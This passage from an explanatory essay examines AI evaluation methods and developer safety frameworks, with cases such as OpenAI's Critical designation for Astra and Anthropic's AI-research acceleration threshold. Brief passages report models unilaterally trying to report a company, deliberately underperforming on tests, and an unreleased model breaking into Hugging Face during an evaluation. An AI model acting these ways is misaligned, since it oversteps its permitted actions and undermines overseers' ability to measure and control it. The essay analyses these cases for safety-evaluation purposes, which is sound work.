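If the researchers had stopped at the first transcripts, they might have reported the effect of dramatic remarks as general. In the controlled scenarios, some models also unexpectedly tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the sea, even though the files said it was harmless. This suggests that the models were partly responding to the kind of story they seemed to be in. Anthropic calls these results preliminary, and they still rely on a judge model, which counted only the most extreme cases.

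Writing down the measure is especially important with an auditor like Petri's, which generates the user, tools and files during each run, so two runs from the same seed can be quite different tests. Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri to find a behaviour and Bloom to measure how common it is, and they ask researchers to publish Bloom's settings with any result. Bloom can also use identical prompts for every model, for comparisons that require them.

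### Whether an open search can find anything new

One objection to all these methods is that they find only what their designers or judge models already have in mind, and there is good evidence for it. Anthropic says that current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, so Petri needs people to supply the ideas. Lu and colleagues' method needed no such ideas, but its results depended on which model acted as the scientist. With GPT-4o as the subject in both cases, a GPT-4o scientist produced 1,330 tasks in 25 groups, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 2,873 in 46 groups. Claude's tasks included quantum-inspired biology and languages for imaginary species, which the GPT-4o scientist had not explored.

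The filter for new tasks has the same weakness, because a model selects which tasks count as interesting. A judge may also fail to recognise success at something far outside its knowledge, so the ability could appear in the records as a failure.

The objection is weaker for results, because the subject's performance can be unknown in advance even when the scientist invents an ordinary kind of task. Lu and colleagues also ran their method with GPT-4o as the scientist and Llama 3 8B as the subject. Llama 3 was released after GPT-4o's training data ended, so that data could not have described its faults. The search still found that Llama could repeat itself endlessly on a logic puzzle. But researchers already knew that small models did this, so the finding was new only for this model.

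Using several scientists, as Lu and colleagues suggest, and several judges would widen the search and allow a rough estimate of how many abilities remain undiscovered. Suppose one search finds 50 abilities, another finds 40, and 20 appear in both lists. The second search has found 20 of the first one's 50, or 40%. If it finds the same share of all abilities, its 40 discoveries imply a total of about 100. The two searches together have found 70, which leaves about 30 missing. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations. It assumes that the searches are independent and that every ability is equally easy to find. But language models learn from much of the same text and probably overlook many of the same things, so the true number missing would be higher than 30.

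## How safety frameworks use measures fixed in advance

When a search turns up a dangerous ability, the developer has to decide whether to release the model, restrict it or stop training it. By then, the developer has usually spent heavily on the model and may have a launch date to protect. Several developers therefore publish safety frameworks, in which they name dangerous capabilities before any model has them and set out what they will do when one appears. They fix these measures in advance but don't intend to train toward them, and they hope the scores will stay low.

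Ordinary training can raise a model's cyber capability. In a capture-the-flag exercise, players break into purpose-built computer systems to find hidden pieces of text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for programming, scored 76% three months later. OpenAI said it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach its "high" level of cyber capability.

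### From a threshold to a decision

A capability threshold is a written description of the abilities that would make a model need stronger protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four. They cover helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, substituting for the rare specialists who could develop new kinds, being in a position to commit sabotage that makes a catastrophe much more likely, and automating or dramatically accelerating research in fields such as AI.

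Anthropic defines its capability thresholds before training a model but chooses the tests for them later. Its 2023 policy relied on prespecified evaluations, but in October 2024 it replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that predefined tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative", and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

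The evidence goes into a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment and any release plans are adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. To assess a model, OpenAI first runs automated tests with fixed warning scores, and experts can then investigate in more depth. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, and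 the company's top management decides.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closer to fixing a score beforehand. The company runs early-warning evaluations for its "critical capability levels". Each evaluation has an alert threshold, which a model should cross before it reaches the dangerous level. Crossing the threshold prompts a closer assessment and gives the company time to prepare.

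The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lists four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories normally define measurable risk tiers for each danger, including at least one that their model has not reached. They also estimate when a model will pass the next tier, though these estimates are as uncertain as other forecasts of specific abilities. OpenAI lists its own categories of systemic risk, including cyber offence, in a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*.

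In all four documents, the tests cover less than the thresholds they are used to assess. A capture-the-flag score measures how well a model attacks systems built for the exercise, while a cyber threshold concerns attacks on real systems that people are defending. Someone has to judge whether the score shows that the model meets the threshold. This is the problem of construct validity again, and here a model's release may depend on that judgment.

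### When a low score suits the developer

A developer may gain from a low score on a test of dangerous capability, because a high score can bring delays, expensive safeguards and restrictions on customers. On a coding benchmark, by contrast, a high score helps to sell the model. The main concern with tests of dangerous capability is therefore errors that make a model look weaker than it is.

Choosing which results to report can produce such errors. Suppose a model's true success rate on a dangerous test is 50%, and a developer tries five equally good set-ups, each with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The lowest of the five scores averages about 44%. If the limit is 50% and the developer reports only the lowest score, the model will usually appear to be below the limit.

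Weak elicitation has the same effect unintentionally. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated the models. A model may also underperform deliberately, which makes a low score even weaker evidence of low capability.

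To find the upper limit of a dangerous ability, an evaluator may have to train the model on tasks like those in the test, which would spoil an ordinary benchmark. This deliberately makes the test a target measure. If the model still fails after serious training, that is much better evidence that the ability is out of reach than a failure without such training. If it succeeds, the score may overstate what the model could do before the training, but that error leads to an unnecessary safeguard rather than a missed danger.

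How far the evaluator should go depends on who else could do the same training. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and a thief can fine-tune a private model after stealing its weights, but a customer who can only send prompts can't. Since 2024, Anthropic's policy has been to match the effort it expects from potential adversaries. The EU code similarly calls for elicitation that matches what people trying to misuse the model could realistically achieve.

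### A randomised trial of help with biology

The most direct test of whether a model helps novices with dangerous biology is to give some of them the model and see what they can do in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in a randomised trial with 153 novices. One group could use the internet and language models available in mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. Participants attempted tasks that together resembled a virology procedure.

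The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of people who completed the core procedure. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Even if 10 people had succeeded with language models and five in the other group, chance could easily have explained the gap. A small or difficult trial can find "no significant difference" even if the model helps considerably. That result is therefore less reassuring when the purpose is to show that a model is safe than when a company is checking whether a new feature is worth paying for.

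After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from the separate tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62 (more than twice as likely). If a model raised the chance of success 1.4-fold on each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three would rise about 2.7-fold. The trial shows no sign of such a gain in completed procedures, but nine completions are too few to rule it out.

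The combined estimate uses more of the data than the registered outcome, but the researchers chose it afterwards, so it is weaker evidence. A safety rule could have prevented this ambiguity by setting a limit beforehand on how much the models could help. If the limit had been a doubling, a developer could have claimed safety only if the whole interval lay below 2, which it does not. The interval also includes 1, so it does not show that the models helped at all.

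This is the easiest of the three cases to verify, because other researchers can check the analysis against the registered plan. Repeating the trial is harder, because it needs a laboratory, participants and months of work, and developers have since replaced the models. OpenAI could not wait for the trial's results. According to Axios, it warned about biological risks in June 2025 and rated its ChatGPT Agent "High" the next month, more than half a year before the results appeared.

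### OpenAI's "Critical" designation for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI wrote its definition of Critical cyber capability more than a year before applying it. A model qualifies if, with tools but without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had also decided in advance that the main consequence would be to require safeguards during development.

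OpenAI had not fixed a score that defined "many" systems or "hardened" targets. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also pointed out that the High threshold would miss a model that greatly increased what human attackers could do but did not yet automate their work.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It based this on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*.

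"Cannot rule out" is a much easier standard to meet than "has". Acting on it is sensible when a mistake could be severe. OpenAI accepted the more burdensome label despite incomplete evidence, which counts against the suspicion that developers always prefer a low result. But if the tests become so easy that every strong model passes them all, OpenAI will be unable to rule out Critical capability in any of those models, and the label will no longer distinguish between them.

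OpenAI still began giving selected customers access two days after the designation, with safeguards that make the public version refuse advanced cyber requests. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. That pause followed both the evidence about Astra and a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by another unreleased OpenAI model, so it cannot be attributed to the threshold alone.

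OpenAI ran the evaluations, interpreted them and chose the safeguards. To check its judgement, an outsider would need access to the model without its cyber protections, which OpenAI gives only to a small group of testers. OpenAI has good reason to restrict this access, since it would also help an attacker, but the restriction means most readers have to rely on OpenAI or on testers it has admitted.

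### Anthropic's twofold acceleration of AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research allows two ways of crossing it. Its models might be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or AI progress might accelerate dramatically, which Anthropic defines as meeting these conditions:

- It observes or expects progress at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is whichever is higher: the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, or the fastest it has observed without them over at least three generations of models.
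- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
- Continuing the trend seems likely to accelerate progress even further.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of baseline progress in one. Suppose developers normally triple computing power and make training three times as efficient each year, for a ninefold gain. At twice that rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which might not double the rate of progress.

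Before Anthropic turned to the pace of progress, it asked whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. By February 2026, models had passed most of its automated tests for this ability, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious weaknesses in the survey. For example, the lowest answer available for the chance that the model could do the job within three months was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%.

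The survey's opening lines also described it to employees as a main input for "ruling out or in" the higher safety level, and its key table referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, and four revised or clarified their views. The fifth never answered directly, but Anthropic had reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR (2026) criticised this claim in its original review but dropped the criticism from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

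The survey could not have supported the conclusion that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, although that conclusion was probably right. METR agreed with it, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use.

Measuring the pace of progress avoids asking people to guess what a model could do, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose an index of capability rose by 19 points in the latest year. If the baseline is 10 points a year, progress has accelerated 1.9-fold. With a baseline of 9, the acceleration is 2.1-fold, which is above the threshold, and with a baseline of 12 it is 1.6-fold.

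The actual estimates are just as close to the threshold. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking they had not.

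METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Such an estimate is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Employees using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, so either productivity gains can differ greatly from overall progress or such reports are unreliable.

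According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in AI progress. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. But the measure is an index of benchmark scores, so training models on the tested tasks could also make progress look faster than it is. METR's finding covers the kinds of task that are easy to measure.

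On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had published an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible, because the assessment concerns a single model while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

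Allowing expectations to count gives a developer more time to prepare safety measures, which may take months. Benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company had finished one of the measures connected with this threshold in October. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards and compared it with the work of outside bug hunters. But outsiders cannot yet compare the expectation with events, so they need to see the forecasts.

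The public can see very little of the measures that safety frameworks use. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that the public has to rely on METR's judgement instead of the data.

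METR had less access and encountered fewer redactions for another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a report has major redactions and covers a model that the company has concluded crosses the research threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one earlier, and Anthropic invited METR without being required to. But outside review is most needed when a company wrongly concludes that its model is just below the threshold, and the policy does not automatically require a review in that case.

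### Binding thresholds and revised ones

A threshold is most useful when a developer would rather not follow it, because a developer that wants to be careful anyway does not need one. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects laboratories to change or find a way to ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but he would like them to honour it even then. A developer that makes exceptions for harmless cases has to judge which cases are harmless when it has the most to gain from an exception.

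Anthropic's experience also shows that rules set early can work badly. Its first policy required evaluations every three months, which left its teams too little time to improve their methods. The policy also called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic's techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. It treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself independently as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but Anthropic later decided that this ability, at the level first considered, did not require them. Keeping these rules would have taken effort away from better tests.

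The February 2026 version also separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. It promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or when it has strong evidence that every competitor about to have one has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. It argues that if only careful developers pause, the least careful will set the pace. OpenAI made a similar allowance in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

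In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses Nathan Calvin's objection that Anthropic has abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model. These are evidence that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices, but having delayed one model does not commit it to delaying another.

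The two arguments for revision support different changes. Better knowledge is a good reason to replace a poor test or move a misplaced threshold, but not to weaken the requirements that apply once a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic justifies weakening those requirements with its argument about competitors, which would apply even if every test were perfect. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate, and Amodei proposes principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

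Timing can also make a justified revision look suspicious. Anthropic revised its research threshold on 8 July 2026, a week before the date on which METR thinks the company may already have crossed it. The revision made clear that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic published the change and its reason, which is reasonable because the threshold is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself. Four months later, the company declared that it had met the revised threshold. Readers would have had less reason for doubt if the next report had assessed the same models under both wordings.

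### Dangers that no threshold names

According to The Decoder, OpenAI's framework covers a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring a danger to be measurable keeps the framework practical, but it also favours risks that already have a test. OpenAI puts less well understood risks into "Research Categories", which it studies without giving them the same thresholds.

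Developers disagree about which capabilities to track. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The same level of persuasive ability could therefore trigger a formal assessment at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

A safety framework may not test for every danger it names. Anthropic's research threshold covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but the company evaluates only AI research, which it treats as an early warning for the rest. METR thinks this assumption is probably right but wants Anthropic to argue for it, ideally with evidence of which fields models automate first.

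OpenAI's cyber threshold describes what a model can do, so OpenAI could not have used it to predict that a model would attack a real company during an evaluation. That attack, a break-in at Hugging Face, involved a different model from Astra and led OpenAI to strengthen its monitoring and containment throughout training. The EU code partly covers such surprises by requiring signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names and to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. But it cannot specify in advance which results from that testing should stop a release.
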